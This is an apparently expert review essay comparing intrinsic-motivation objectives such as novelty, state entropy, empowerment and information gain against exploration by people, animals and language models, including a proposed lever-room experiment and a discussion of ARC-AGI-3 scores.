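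The researchers tried seven sets of internal signals per agent and reported the highest score. Choosing the best network layer made little difference for DIAYN, whose seven scores were all between 81.3% and 82.1%, and more for NGU, whose scores ranged from 59.8% to 65.4%.

Kutscher and colleagues also looked for a pattern that Brezovec and colleagues had found in the flies, where the difference in activity between the two halves of the brain follows turning speed and the sum follows forward speed. In the Inferior Posterior Slope, the correlations are 0.191 for turning speed and 0.429 for forward speed. An artificial network has no left and right halves, so the researchers reduced DIAYN's activity to ten components and searched all 45 pairs for the one that best fitted the pattern. That pair's correlations were 0.153 and 0.413, against 0.021 and 0.113 for the best pair in an untrained network.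 Training clearly created some of this structure, but the researchers chose the agent's pair for its fit rather than having it set by anatomy, as it was in the fly.

### One skill for each fly

DIAYN also came closest to matching the spread of turning biases among the flies. Kutscher and colleagues propose that evolution gives each fly a fairly fixed strategy that differs across the population, so that together the flies cover more ground. In their comparison, each of DIAYN's nine runs used one skill and represented one fly.

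Most of the other agents couldn't differ between runs in the way DIAYN did. Fourteen of the 20 objectives don't use skills, so all nine of their runs recorded the same agent. Four of the skill-learning methods switched skills every five or ten seconds, which averages out any differences over half an hour. Only CSF, another skill-learning method, kept one skill per run as DIAYN did. Its spread was 1.03, compared with 0.34 for an untrained DIAYN network, so keeping one skill isn't enough to produce DIAYN's spread of 2.27. A fairer test would train nine agents for each objective from different random starts. If some agents trained to seek surprise came to prefer left and others right, they would also look like a varied population.

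The spread that a model should reproduce depends heavily on two of the nine flies. Removing the two most lopsided flies and recomputing from the published counts reduces the spread from 1.90 to 0.42. Untrained networks, with spreads of 0.23 to 0.39, would then resemble the flies more closely than DIAYN does. Kutscher and colleagues also report that part of the bias came from how each fly was sitting on the ball. Larger studies they cite did find persistent turning preferences in individual flies, but nine flies are too few to show how large a spread a model should reproduce.

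The comparison also leaves out how often the animals turned. The flies made about 15 turns a minute, while DIAYN made six and NGU fewer than one. Potential empowerment was closer, at 18, but it nearly always turned right.

An objective that makes an agent behave like a fly also doesn't necessarily help it learn something useful. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 objectives by how well an agent's exploration prepared it for later tasks. Curiosity objectives did best overall. In a version of Crafter, many competency methods did no better than random exploration.

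### Zebrafish that stop swimming

Larval zebrafish swim against a current to hold their position. If researchers fix a fish's head and show it stripes that create an illusion of drifting backwards, it swims but gets nowhere. After a while it gives up, then later tries again. Experiments by Yu Mu and colleagues showed that glia, brain cells other than neurons, build up a signal of failure that eventually stops the swimming.

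Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, tested which objectives make a simulated fish behave this way. Their winner, 3M-Progress, uses two models of what happens after each movement. The agent learns one while swimming normally, and the researchers then freeze it. It learns the other in the situation where swimming doesn't work. The mismatch between the two models' predictions determines the reward:

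reward = |average mismatch lately − mismatch now|

Suppose the recent average is 2 and swimming produces a mismatch of 5. The reward is 3, but it falls towards zero as the average rises towards 5. If the agent then stops swimming and the mismatch drops to zero, the reward jumps to nearly 5. This reward shrinks as the average falls, and swimming becomes rewarding again. The agent therefore keeps alternating between swimming and rest.

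Agents with 3M-Progress switched between swimming and rest, as the fish did. Those with ICM, RND, γ-Progress or Disagreement, which rewards disagreement among several predictive models, eventually settled into constant swimming or constant rest. The researchers also matched each recorded brain cell to the most similar unit in the artificial network. With 3M-Progress, the matched units accounted for nearly all the variation in a fish's brain activity that another fish's activity could predict.

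This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Keller and colleagues designed 3M-Progress to reproduce what zebrafish do. Its mismatch signal corresponds to the neurons that detect failed swimming, and its running average corresponds to the glia. The frozen model also came from an agent that the researchers had rewarded for swimming to a target and then resting, and the rival objectives had no such pretrained model. The study shows that this mechanism can produce the behaviour, but a fair comparison would use an animal or a task that the researchers had not used to design it.

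Neither study compares 3M-Progress with DIAYN or empowerment. The fly study's 20 objectives did not include 3M-Progress, and the zebrafish study did not include DIAYN or any form of empowerment. None of the four objectives tested in both studies came first in either.

### Novelty in a mouse maze

Mice in a large maze are more like a player in a new game, because they have a space to explore. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg and colleagues gave mice overnight access to a maze whose corridors forked six times before ending in a wall. The mice spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and kept exploring even without any reward.

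In *Representational similarity modulates neural and behavioral signatures of novelty*, Becker, Modirshanechi and Gerstner (2026) fitted novelty-seeking models to these mice, using only their behaviour before they first found water. A standard model counts visits to each place separately, so an unvisited dead end is completely new even if the mouse has just visited the one next to it. In the best-fitting model, visiting a dead end also made the neighbouring dead end and the fork between them more familiar.

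Becker and colleagues showed that a novelty model can fit worse than it should because it treats similar places as unrelated. They compared only different kinds of novelty, so their result doesn't show that mice prefer novelty to information or control. Much of the mice's behaviour also remains unexplained. Rosenberg and colleagues' best predictive models, which assumed no particular motive, left 1.24 bits of uncertainty about each choice, compared with 1.58 bits for a random choice among three directions.

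Novelty doesn't always attract mice, either. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models how mice approached an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. The mice differed markedly, since a new object may be dangerous as well as rewarding. People have much less to fear from a new game, so a model of mouse exploration may need a term for danger that a model of human play can leave out.

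## Why the studies name different winners

Novelty, state entropy, empowerment and learning progress have each come first in at least one comparison with human behaviour. Two animal studies favoured objectives that no study of people has tested. The table leaves out EMPA because Tsividis and colleagues compared it with a deep-learning agent, not with other objectives.

| Study | Setting | Subjects | Candidate objectives | What the researchers scored | Best match |
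|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matusch and colleagues | Three Atari games and Minecraft | Artificial agents, compared with recorded human play | State entropy, information gain, empowerment | Lifetime totals | State entropy, but only with the idle agent included |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Crafter | 24 adults, 26 children, artificial agents | State entropy, information gain, empowerment | Session totals | State entropy and empowerment, plus information gain in adults |
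| Brändle and colleagues | Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 players | Empowerment, uncertainty | Single choices | Empowerment, with a smaller weight for uncertainty |
| Yaman and colleagues | Another combining game | 1,243 people | Empowerment, uncertainty and others | Single choices | Uncertainty, with no clear effect of empowerment |
| Xu and colleagues | Image maze without chance | 12 people | Novelty, surprise | Single choices | Novelty |
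| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Image maze with a random part | 57 people | Novelty, surprise, information gain | Single choices | Novelty |
| Ten and colleagues | Guessing what monsters eat | 382 people | Learning progress, success | Single choices | Both together |
| Poli and colleagues | Hide-and-seek | 55 adults | Learning progress, novelty | Decisions to leave and where to go next | Progress for leaving, mainly novelty for where to go |
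| Molinaro and colleagues | Potion recipes | 175 students | Performance, visible and hidden learning progress | Single choices | Performance with hidden progress |
| Kutscher and colleagues | Walking on a ball in the dark | Nine fruit flies | 20 objectives | Turns and brain activity | DIAYN |
| Keller and colleagues (2025) | Swimming that gets nowhere | Zebrafish larvae | 3M-Progress and four curiosity objectives | Swimming and brain activity | 3M-Progress |

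### Different candidates

Researchers can only find a winner among the objectives they test, and no study of people has tested all six. The studies of people in the table compared only eight of the 15 possible pairs, going by the researchers' own labels and counting uncertainty in the combining games as a form of novelty. Four of the seven missing pairs involve learning progress, which researchers have compared with novelty but not with surprise, information gain, state entropy or empowerment. Researchers tested three objectives in the larger image maze and three in Crafter, and information gain was the only one tested in both.

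The fly study included a version of all six, though not 3M-Progress. Even among the 24 objectives that Keller and colleagues compared, the best one changed with the environment. In body-control tasks where agents sensed their own joints, several curiosity objectives did about equally well. In a version of Crafter that agents played from images, plain prediction error did particularly well, while many entropy and competency objectives that had beaten random exploration in the body-control tasks did not beat it here. The objectives were ranked by how useful the agents' experience was for later tasks, not by how closely the agents resembled people. But if usefulness depends this much on the environment, resemblance may too.

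### One word for several quantities

Empowerment has the widest range of meanings. In Little Alchemy 2, it counts the elements that a given element can lead to. In the Atari study, it is information measured under the agent's own habits, and in Crafter it is channel capacity summed over states. Kutscher and colleagues use four versions in one study. Potential empowerment is the channel capacity. Forward and process empowerment reward outcomes that the chosen action made more probable than the agent's usual mix of actions would have. Empowerment gain is the difference between a quickly updated estimate of the capacity and a slowly updated one. The agents using these four versions ranged from making no turns to making about 500 a minute, so a finding about one version is weak evidence about the others.

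Two definitions of empowerment can rank every element in the same order and still favour different choices. In Little Alchemy 2, the element "human" leads to 83 elements. If failure counts as one more outcome, its channel capacity is log₂ 84, or 6.4 bits. Suppose a player can either take an even chance of making "human", and get nothing if it fails, or be certain of making an element that leads to 30 others. The gamble is worth more by count (41.5 against 30) but less by capacity (3.2 bits against 5.0). A regression that uses counts would therefore understate how much a player who cares about capacity values empowerment.

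Some researchers also use the name "information gain" for a visit count. Lidayan and colleagues say their measure captures how novel a player's behaviour is. Like the uncertainty formula in Little Alchemy 2, it favours options the player has rarely tried, which is close to what the maze researchers call novelty. In the maze study, information gain means the change in a player's beliefs. Information gain was associated with success among adults in Crafter but did worse than novelty in the maze, and these results don't conflict because the measures differ.

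The studies also label algorithms differently. Matusch and colleagues class ICM, which rewards prediction error, as a form of input entropy, while Lidayan and colleagues cite it in their preprint as an example of information gain. This may explain why *From Curiosity to Competence* says that agents seeking novelty or information gain often get stuck on random noise, while Modirshanechi and colleagues say that agents seeking information gain eventually stop pursuing it. Agents get stuck on noise if they seek prediction error, but not if they seek a real change in beliefs.

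In one case, different names hide a close similarity. State entropy is the average of −log p(s), which is how Modirshanechi and colleagues calculate novelty. If a player spends half their time in one room, a quarter in another and an eighth in each of two more, the rooms have novelties of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The average over the session is

½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 3 + ⅛ · 3 = 1.75 bits

This is the state entropy of the session. Novelty won in studies that scored single clicks, and entropy did well in studies that scored totals, so the two could be the same tendency measured on different scales. The match isn't perfect, since a player mid-game knows only the visits so far, and high entropy can also be a by-product of skill.

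### What counts as a state

The maze result depends on treating every random image as a separate state. A player who has spent 100 of 300 moves in the random part of the maze then finds each random image more novel than the images outside it. If the player instead treats the random part as one place, its novelty is only 1.6 bits, compared with 3.6 for each of the other images, so a player seeking novelty would leave. The model comparison therefore supports novelty only as measured for single images. How much people group similar images is a separate question, and the mouse-maze study suggests that animals group similar places.

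Seemingly minor technical choices can also change the results. Matusch and colleagues used the same cut-offs between brightness levels for every agent in a game. When they set the cut-offs separately for each agent, the correlation between human similarity and information gain based on raw counts went from −0.36 to 0.40, so that result is poor evidence either way. The correlation for the version of information gain they chose only fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

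Lidayan and colleagues illustrate state entropy in Crafter with combinations of location, health and carried items, but their calculation ignores location and movement. A player who explores by crossing the entire map without touching anything therefore adds nothing to the measured entropy.

### Payment, knowledge and time

Payment clearly changes how much people explore, but there is little evidence that it changes which objective describes them best. It could plausibly explain the disagreement, because novelty's clearest wins come from people searching for a goal, with money at stake in the larger maze. But two studies changed the incentives or instructions within a single game, and the winner did not change in either. Novelty won in the larger maze whatever the known goal was worth, and the model combining progress and success won in the monster game with or without the instruction to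 learn. Paying people for discoveries in Tiny Alchemy did not remove the empowerment effect either.

There is stronger evidence that prior knowledge affects which objective wins. When Brändle and colleagues scrambled the names and pictures, the preference for empowerment disappeared but the preference for uncertainty did not, so this change alone was enough to alter the winner. This also fits the wider pattern, since empowerment did well in games where people recognised tools and materials, while novelty did well in mazes of images that gave no clue to where they led. Seeking empowerment requires some idea of what actions will make possible, whereas seeking novelty requires only a memory of what one has seen. *From Curiosity to Competence* similarly criticises artificial agents that seek empowerment or control for often assuming a fixed model of the world and neglecting how exploration might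 change it.

How long people play also affects the result. Early choices do little to distinguish novelty, surprise and information gain, because all three tend to favour untried options. In hide-and-seek, the effect of novelty faded over the session. In Crafter, according to the preprint by Lidayan and colleagues, players often reached achievements very quickly in the first 500 steps, or about 100 seconds, and more slowly afterwards. An average over a whole session mixes these stages, and the mix depends on who kept playing. In Little Alchemy 2, the 16 people who each tried more than 10,000 combinations were about 0.05% of the players but made at least 3.4% of the attempts. The researchers' regression included terms for playing time, so this is less of a problem there than in a comparison of totals.

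### Why some objectives can hardly be separated

Even researchers who agree on every definition can choose a game in which two objectives predict the same behaviour. The reason is easiest to see for a single decision, in which a player in state s takes an action A and reaches a next state S′. Kiefer shows that mutual information can be written as a difference between two entropies. For this decision, the information passing from action to outcome is

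I(S′; A | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, A)

H(S′ | s) measures the variety of next states, given how the player chooses. H(S′ | s, A) measures the uncertainty that remains when the action is known, which is the part due to chance. Rearranging gives

variety = control + chance

Control is the player's realised empowerment in state s. Chance is the average surprise of a player who knows the odds. Variety is the entropy of the next state. Any two of these determine the third.

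In a deterministic game, every action has one fixed result, so the chance term is zero and control equals variety. Empowerment proper takes the maximum over all the ways the player could choose:

E(s) = max over p(a) of H(S′ | s) = log₂ k

where k is the number of different next states within reach. Entropy is highest when all k are equally likely, and the player can arrange this by choosing suitable actions. Buttons that duplicate another button's result add nothing. In such a game, looking for places with high empowerment means looking for places with many exits, and a player who wants to see many states has reason to look for the same places.

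Surprise and information gain also coincide in a deterministic game if the player knows that it is deterministic. Suppose a lever always shows the same one of eight pictures, and the player has no idea which. The first pull gives 3 bits of each, and later pulls give none. The two measures differed from the start in the three-button example because that player thought the outcomes might be random.

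The link between empowerment and entropy is weaker over a whole session, because the previous state also carries information about the next one:

H(S′) = I(S; S′) + I(S′; A | S) + H(S′ | S, A)

A player who walks once down a corridor of 1,024 rooms has a state entropy of 10 bits but a realised empowerment of zero, because they only ever walk forward. Agents in the Atari study showed a similar gap. In Breakout, the ICM agent trained on curiosity alone had a state entropy of 16.2 natural-log units and a realised empowerment of 0.40, about 2.5% of the entropy. This helps explain why Matusch and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.66 between the two objectives, even though most actions in their games had a single outcome.

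Randomness makes the objectives differ even for a single decision. In a hypothetical game with three rooms of four levers each, every pull shows a picture. The player knows the odds and pulls all the levers equally often.

| Room | Variety (bits) | Chance, or average surprise (bits) | Control, or empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: each lever always shows its own picture | 2 | 0 | 2 |
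| Random: every lever shows any of the same eight pictures | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed: each lever shows one of its own two pictures | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A player who seeks variety likes the random and mixed rooms equally and the fixed room least. A surprise-seeker likes the random room most, then the mixed one. An empowerment-seeker likes the fixed and mixed rooms equally and the random room least. A player who seeks information gain has nothing left to learn in any of them. Kiefer also discusses maximum occupancy, an objective that rewards both unpredictable actions and unpredictable outcomes. With equal weights on the two, the fixed room scores 2 bits, the random room 5 and the mixed room 3. Maximum occupancy adds the chance term that empowerment subtracts, so it favours the random room, which an empowerment-seeker would avoid.

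Irreversible choices can lead objectives to predict different behavior, even in a game without randomness. Suppose a game has eight rooms and lasts 90 moves. From any room, the player can stay, go to any other room, or jump through a trapdoor into a cellar with no exit.

Every room has an empowerment of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the cellar has none, so an empowerment-seeker who knows the layout keeps the trapdoor as an option but never jumps. An entropy-seeker who plans ahead spends ten moves in each room and the last ten in the cellar. This gives 3.17 bits of state entropy, compared with 3 bits for never jumping and 2.5 for jumping halfway through. A novelty-seeker who looks only one step ahead jumps as soon as the cellar is the only place they haven't seen. If the cellar had exits to all nine places, every place would have the same empowerment, and an empowerment-seeker would have no reason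 to avoid the cellar.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could build a better test around the fixed, random and mixed rooms. Players would enter from a central hall and could return to it at any time. Every room would have the same number of levers, the same delay between pictures and an exit in the same position, so that none was easier to leave. Researchers could then vary control and chance separately.

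Two more rooms would give players something to learn. In one, the next picture would depend on the last two levers pulled, so a player's predictions could keep improving for some time. The other would contain a lock with 24 possible codes, and each failure would make hidden progress by ruling one out. The expected information gain of an attempt is 0.25 bits with all 24 codes left, 0.81 bits with four left and 1 bit with two left. A player who seeks information gain should therefore become more interested with every failure, while one who follows improvements in their score would see no progress and leave. A model that counts hidden progress, as in the potion experiment, would again predict staying, so the researchers should test it as a separate candidate.

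Participants would get a flat payment for attending, or none, and no points, and could stop whenever they liked. The instructions would explain the controls but set no goal. The larger maze offers a precedent, since Modirshanechi and colleagues told participants that the researchers could not say whether outcomes were deterministic or random. Half of the participants would see abstract pictures and the other half recognisable objects whose uses fit the levers' effects, with the same rules for both groups. If empowerment wins in some games because of people's knowledge, its advantage should appear only with the recognisable objects. A further group, paid for finding a particular picture, would show whether payment changes which objective wins or only how much people explore.

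All candidate models should use the same states, initially one for each picture. Afterwards, people would sort the pictures into groups and draw how the rooms connect. The researchers would then fit every model again, using each person's own groups as the states. If novelty won with single pictures but lost with groups, the result would depend on how the states were defined.

The fitted players should have the same memory, planning and softmax rule, and differ only in what they are rewarded for, as in the larger maze. Candidate objectives would include novelty, state entropy, surprise, information gain and learning progress, with channel capacity and realised empowerment listed separately. The researchers should also include a player rewarded only when its actions work, one that repeats habits, and mixtures of objectives. They should fit the first minutes and the later part of each session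 separately, since a person may change objectives during play.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check model recovery on simulated data with about as much noise and as many moves as they expect from people, and publish the full table of results. If two models regularly fit each other's data best, the researchers should change the rooms or treat the two as one candidate. Novelty and state entropy are the most likely pair to fail, because state entropy is average novelty. A trapdoor would help separate them, but a player can use it only once per game and cannot know beforehand that the cellar has no exit. The study would therefore need many short games per person, each with new pictures and the same trapdoor.

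## Whether an agent given the best-fitting objective would explore like a person

Suppose the lever experiment clearly showed that information gain best predicts what people do in that game. Building a human-like explorer from this result would require two further claims to be true. People would have to choose levers because of the information, not for a reason that merely correlates with it. An agent trained to seek information would also have to end up making similar choices.

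An objective can predict how people explore without causing them to explore that way, if a high score on it is a by-product of competence. In Crafter, agents rewarded only for achievements and survival had about as much state entropy as novelty-seekers, because good players see a lot of the game. To show a cause, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing how much information an option offers while holding its novelty and usefulness fixed, and checking whether choices change in response.

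Even if an objective causes human choices, an agent given that objective may behave differently. People bring knowledge of keys and doors to a game, remember earlier sessions and plan ahead, and an agent may do none of this. The agent's reward is also usually an estimate, calculated over states that may not match the ones people distinguish. For example, APT's reward was an estimate of entropy, but its entropy was low by the measure used in the Crafter study.

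### Language models in Little Alchemy 2

Pan and colleagues compared language models with the Little Alchemy 2 players whom Brändle and colleagues studied. Each model made 500 attempts, and before each one it received the rules, its inventory and a record of its earlier attempts. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, found 177 elements on average. People found 42 within their first 500 attempts, GPT-4o found 35, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 found 25 and 9. In a regression on the elements each player chose, empowerment had a higher weight for o1 than for people, and a weight near zero for most of the other models.

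All these models date from 2024, so the results are little evidence of what language models can do now, but they still help show how a fitted weight relates to behaviour. Like people, o1 favoured both empowering and neglected elements, but it found four times as many as people did.

Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. About 90% of the people made fewer than 500 attempts, so their average of 42 elements includes many short sessions. Paid players of Tiny Alchemy, who averaged 466 attempts, found 89 elements in a smaller game. o1's training data may also have included the recipes, since players publish them online.

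A higher weight on empowerment may also reflect more consistent choices rather than a stronger wish for control. If both of the weights that Brändle and colleagues estimated for people doubled, a player would choose more consistently while valuing empowerment and uncertainty in the same proportion. A pair one unit higher in empowerment would then have a 68% chance of being the real choice, up from 59%. Since o1 had the highest weight for uncertainty too, it may just have been more consistent.

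Pan and colleagues calculated empowerment by raising an element's value whenever the player used it to make something new and lowering it after a failure. A player who keeps returning to whatever worked recently will therefore appear to seek empowerment, even if they aren't thinking about future possibilities.

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found nearly as many elements as people but spent more of its attempts on new combinations that failed. In its written reasoning for its 200th attempt, it checked which pairs it had already tried and guessed that city and water might make a port or harbour. It tried them without success. It also considered "continent", which has more potential uses, but didn't choose it. Here it was looking for an untried pair that would plausibly work. A player who only wants success would reason the same way, and the human data could not rule out that motive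 either.

Pan and colleagues also intervened inside the larger LLaMA model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate units, to find the units that best tracked each quantity. The best unit for uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73) and the best for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55), while activity in layer 1 best predicted the choice. They concluded that the model settles on a choice too early, before computing empowerment. This is doubtful because the model's output comes from its last layer, the 80th.

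The intervention is better evidence of a cause. When the researchers set the empowerment unit to zero, the model's weight for empowerment fell further. Setting the uncertainty unit to zero made most attempts invalid, so that unit apparently did more than represent curiosity about neglected elements. But strengthening the units did not make the model explore better, and even slight changes in either direction made it play worse.

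### Rewards that fail even at their maximum

Some intrinsic rewards do not lead to good exploration even if an agent maximises them perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. Training an agent on an objective may therefore not make it explore well, although this seems more direct than adjusting a network that learned something else.

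At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits that the agent controls and colours that vary at random. The agent already knows the odds of the colours, so it learns nothing from the display. It can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspection is more informative because an agent that inspects could still simulate the display afterwards, while one that plays can't recover the answer it skipped.

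An agent rewarded for novelty chooses play if the game lasts long enough, because the display keeps showing a variety of symbols. A surprise-seeker chooses play because it can never predict the colours. An empowerment-seeker also chooses play, since a display that responds to its buttons gives it one bit of control and a blank one gives it none. Only an agent seeking information gain inspects. But if it values information equally however late it arrives, it is indifferent, because waiting long enough in silence makes it almost certain that the alarm will never ring.

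The paper has separate small examples in which an agent that maximises state entropy or DIAYN (the objective that best matched the fruit flies) also ends up with less information than it could have had. By contrast, total information gain always favours the more informative way of acting if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability.

Small changes to the formula can undo this advantage. Suppose an agent doesn't know the values of four coin tosses. One action reveals all four at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain prefers the first action, by 4 bits to 3. But suppose the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's beliefs:

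Σ |p_new − p_old|

The agent starts with a probability of 1/16 for each of the 16 possible sequences. Learning the whole sequence at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other 15 by 1/16 each, for a total reward of 1.875. Learning a single toss halves the number of possibilities and earns 1, so learning three tosses one at a time earns 3. An agent with this reward therefore chooses to learn three tosses separately over learning all four at once, because its probabilities change more times even though it learns less.

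These proofs compare perfect optimisers and don't cover training or what people would choose. But they do imply that a failure to explore is not always a technical fault that more training would fix.

### Estimates, world models and memory

Agents in rich games cannot calculate information gain exactly, because they would have to keep a probability for every way the game might work. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) examines a method that needs less computation. It rewards the agent for observations that help a sequence model predict what comes later. The model improves its predictions as it reads the record of play, without retraining.

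They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can equal information gain in every environment. For the reward they recommend, the average over a long episode is

reward = information gain + how much the current state reveals about the next one

The second term can mislead an agent. For example, a player might know every rule of a maze in which a slide drops them at random into one of four rooms, each leading to a different room. When they land, they learn nothing new about the rules, but they do learn which room comes next. This earns them 2 bits of reward every time, so an agent trained on this reward could keep riding the slide forever.

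The same researchers also proved, however, that the reward approaches true information gain as the episode gets longer if an action's effect doesn't depend on where the player is. The three-button game meets this condition because the player always starts from the same spot, but most video games don't.

An agent's knowledge of its world also affects how it behaves under a given objective. *From Curiosity to Competence* tested novelty, information gain and empowerment on a small grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The first agent knew its exact position and counted what happened after each action. When rewarded for information gain, it discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment alone, it stayed in its starting position and never died. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored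 most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

The second agent, Dreamer, had to learn the states from images. When rewarded for empowerment, it explored the room it started in but never got through the narrow exit. Adding empowerment to information gain helped less than it had for the first agent. The two agents are not cleanly comparable, because the researchers also had to simplify empowerment for Dreamer by assuming that it acted at random instead of finding the mix of actions that gives the most control. Still, neither empowerment agent behaved anything like people do in Little Alchemy 2. A positive regression weight for empowerment describes one influence on players who already have reasons to try things, so it doesn't show that empowerment alone would make an agent explore fully.

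Keller and colleagues, who compared 24 objectives, also found that results depended on how the agent represented what it saw. In the image-based version of Crafter, empowerment and skill-learning objectives worked better when the agent did not have to reconstruct each image. They suspect that these objectives do poorly with images because mutual information is hard to estimate from them. They also found that more practice inside the agent's own model of Crafter improved its initial play but made it worse at adapting to a new task later.

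How an agent explores can depend as much on what it remembers as on its reward formula. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Game Boy games with a novelty reward equal to one minus the similarity between the current screen and the most similar screen seen so far. They cleared the record of past screens before every episode. The agents often learned a single route to one very new screen, such as the entrance to a new map, and kept taking it. A person who had found the entrance yesterday would probably go somewhere else today. When the researchers kept the screens found by earlier generations of agents in the record, later generations had to find something different.

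Ashok and colleagues then had a language model write guides to the games based on the most novel stretches of play. The guides improved its performance on some tasks by up to 22% but reduced it by 30% in the worst case, so novel events were evidently not always useful.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The strongest current models no longer lag behind people in unfamiliar puzzle games. The best-known test is ARC-AGI-3, which Liu and colleagues used in their think-aloud study. In the spring of 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, according to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and The Decoder reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By December, several models scored close to 100%.

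The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

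| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%. Ashok and colleagues tested only small or older models on Game Boy games, and the best completed 49.3% of 500 short tasks. They say that people can do all the tasks, but report no measured human score.

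The difference between harnesses illustrates why an objective doesn't determine behaviour. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model at the same reasoning effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, it scored 96.7%. Whatever GPT-6 Astra's objective was in these games, what it could remember changed how well it played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

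A high score does not mean that a model explores like a person. The scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions on each level:

score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. The maximum for a level is 115%, so an agent that takes half as many actions as the baseline scores only a little higher than one that matches it. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If the aim were to reproduce human exploration, taking half as many actions as people do would be a failure, just as taking twice as many would.

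Action counts are only a rough guide to exploration, because they combine moves made to learn the rules with moves made to win. They also depend on luck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where one early choice could rule out the shortest solution, which was one reason the organisers stopped using the second-best human as the baseline. The baseline in the Astra report is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Participants also earned $5 for each game they completed, on top of $115 per session, so they had a reason to solve the games instead of just exploring them.

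Results on the public games are even weaker evidence. *Explore Before You Solve* sorted the 25 public games by the strategies that work in them and concluded that simple heuristics are enough for every game. *Schema* (2026), which has a language model write a program describing how each game works, cleared all 183 public levels with Claude Fable 5, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. That is efficient, but it doesn't show why the model went to one object before another. Astra's scores are better evidence that it can learn something new, because they come from games that are not public.

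A proper comparison would fit the same objectives to the moves of people and models in the same games. The data for this exist, since Liu and colleagues collected published records of language models playing ARC-AGI-3 alongside their recordings of 136,876 human actions.

### Which kind of likeness is worth having

An agent can visit the same parts of a game as people do without making the same choices. The Atari study measured coverage, meaning which parts of a game a player visits. Two players who visit the same rooms in opposite orders have identical coverage. The maze studies used a stricter test and checked whether their models preferred the same option as a person with the same history.

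An agent resembles a person in mechanism if it arrives at its choices in a similar way. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize let it write programs, it built a simulator for one maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is closer to EMPA, which learns theories about objects, than to an agent that gets a bonus for rare screens. Recordings of players testing hypotheses suggest that people think in rules too, but people don't write software to model each game.

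Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents are not curious, however much they explore. They say that a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond, improve these predictions through interaction, choose actions because it expects them to improve the predictions further, and keep the improvement after the original observations leave its context. In their example, one agent tests hypotheses about a new material in arbitrary order, while another runs the experiment it expects to be most informative. They count only the second as curious, even if both eventually run the same experiments.

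The central question is whether a language model with fixed weights can meet these conditions. Amayuelas and colleagues regard ordinary interaction as new input to an unchanged function, although they leave open whether some computation within the context could count as learning. Elmoznino and colleagues start from the opposite view, that a well-trained sequence model already updates its beliefs as it reads. The code that Astra wrote and revised appears to meet the first two conditions, at least within a game, but scores can't show whether Astra chose moves for the sake of learning. Amayuelas and colleagues are right to ask for evidence about mechanism. But their requirement that learning outlast the context is partly a choice of definition, since a person who forgot a game overnight could still have been curious while playing it.

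An agent has values like a person's if it wants the same things, including when nobody has given it a task. Most experiments with language models cannot test this, because the researchers told the models what to achieve. Pan and colleagues asked their models to discover new elements, so even a perfect match with human choices would not have shown that o1 enjoyed having possibilities.

Whether an agent should explore like a person depends on what it is for. If researchers want a model of human players, or a game designer wants a simulated person to test a level, the agent should copy people's mistakes. If the agent has to search for a drug or a software fault, the attraction to random states that people showed in the image maze would waste time and money, as would opening files only because they were unfamiliar.

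But a preference for novelty can be useful. In the experiments by Keller and colleagues, NGU, the novelty objective that came second in the fly study, prepared agents best for later tasks in the image-based game. Exploring more than the current task requires can help when the next task is unknown. People in the maze experiment could not benefit from this extra exploration, because the experiment ended after the fifth search and they had no further use for what they had learned about the random images.

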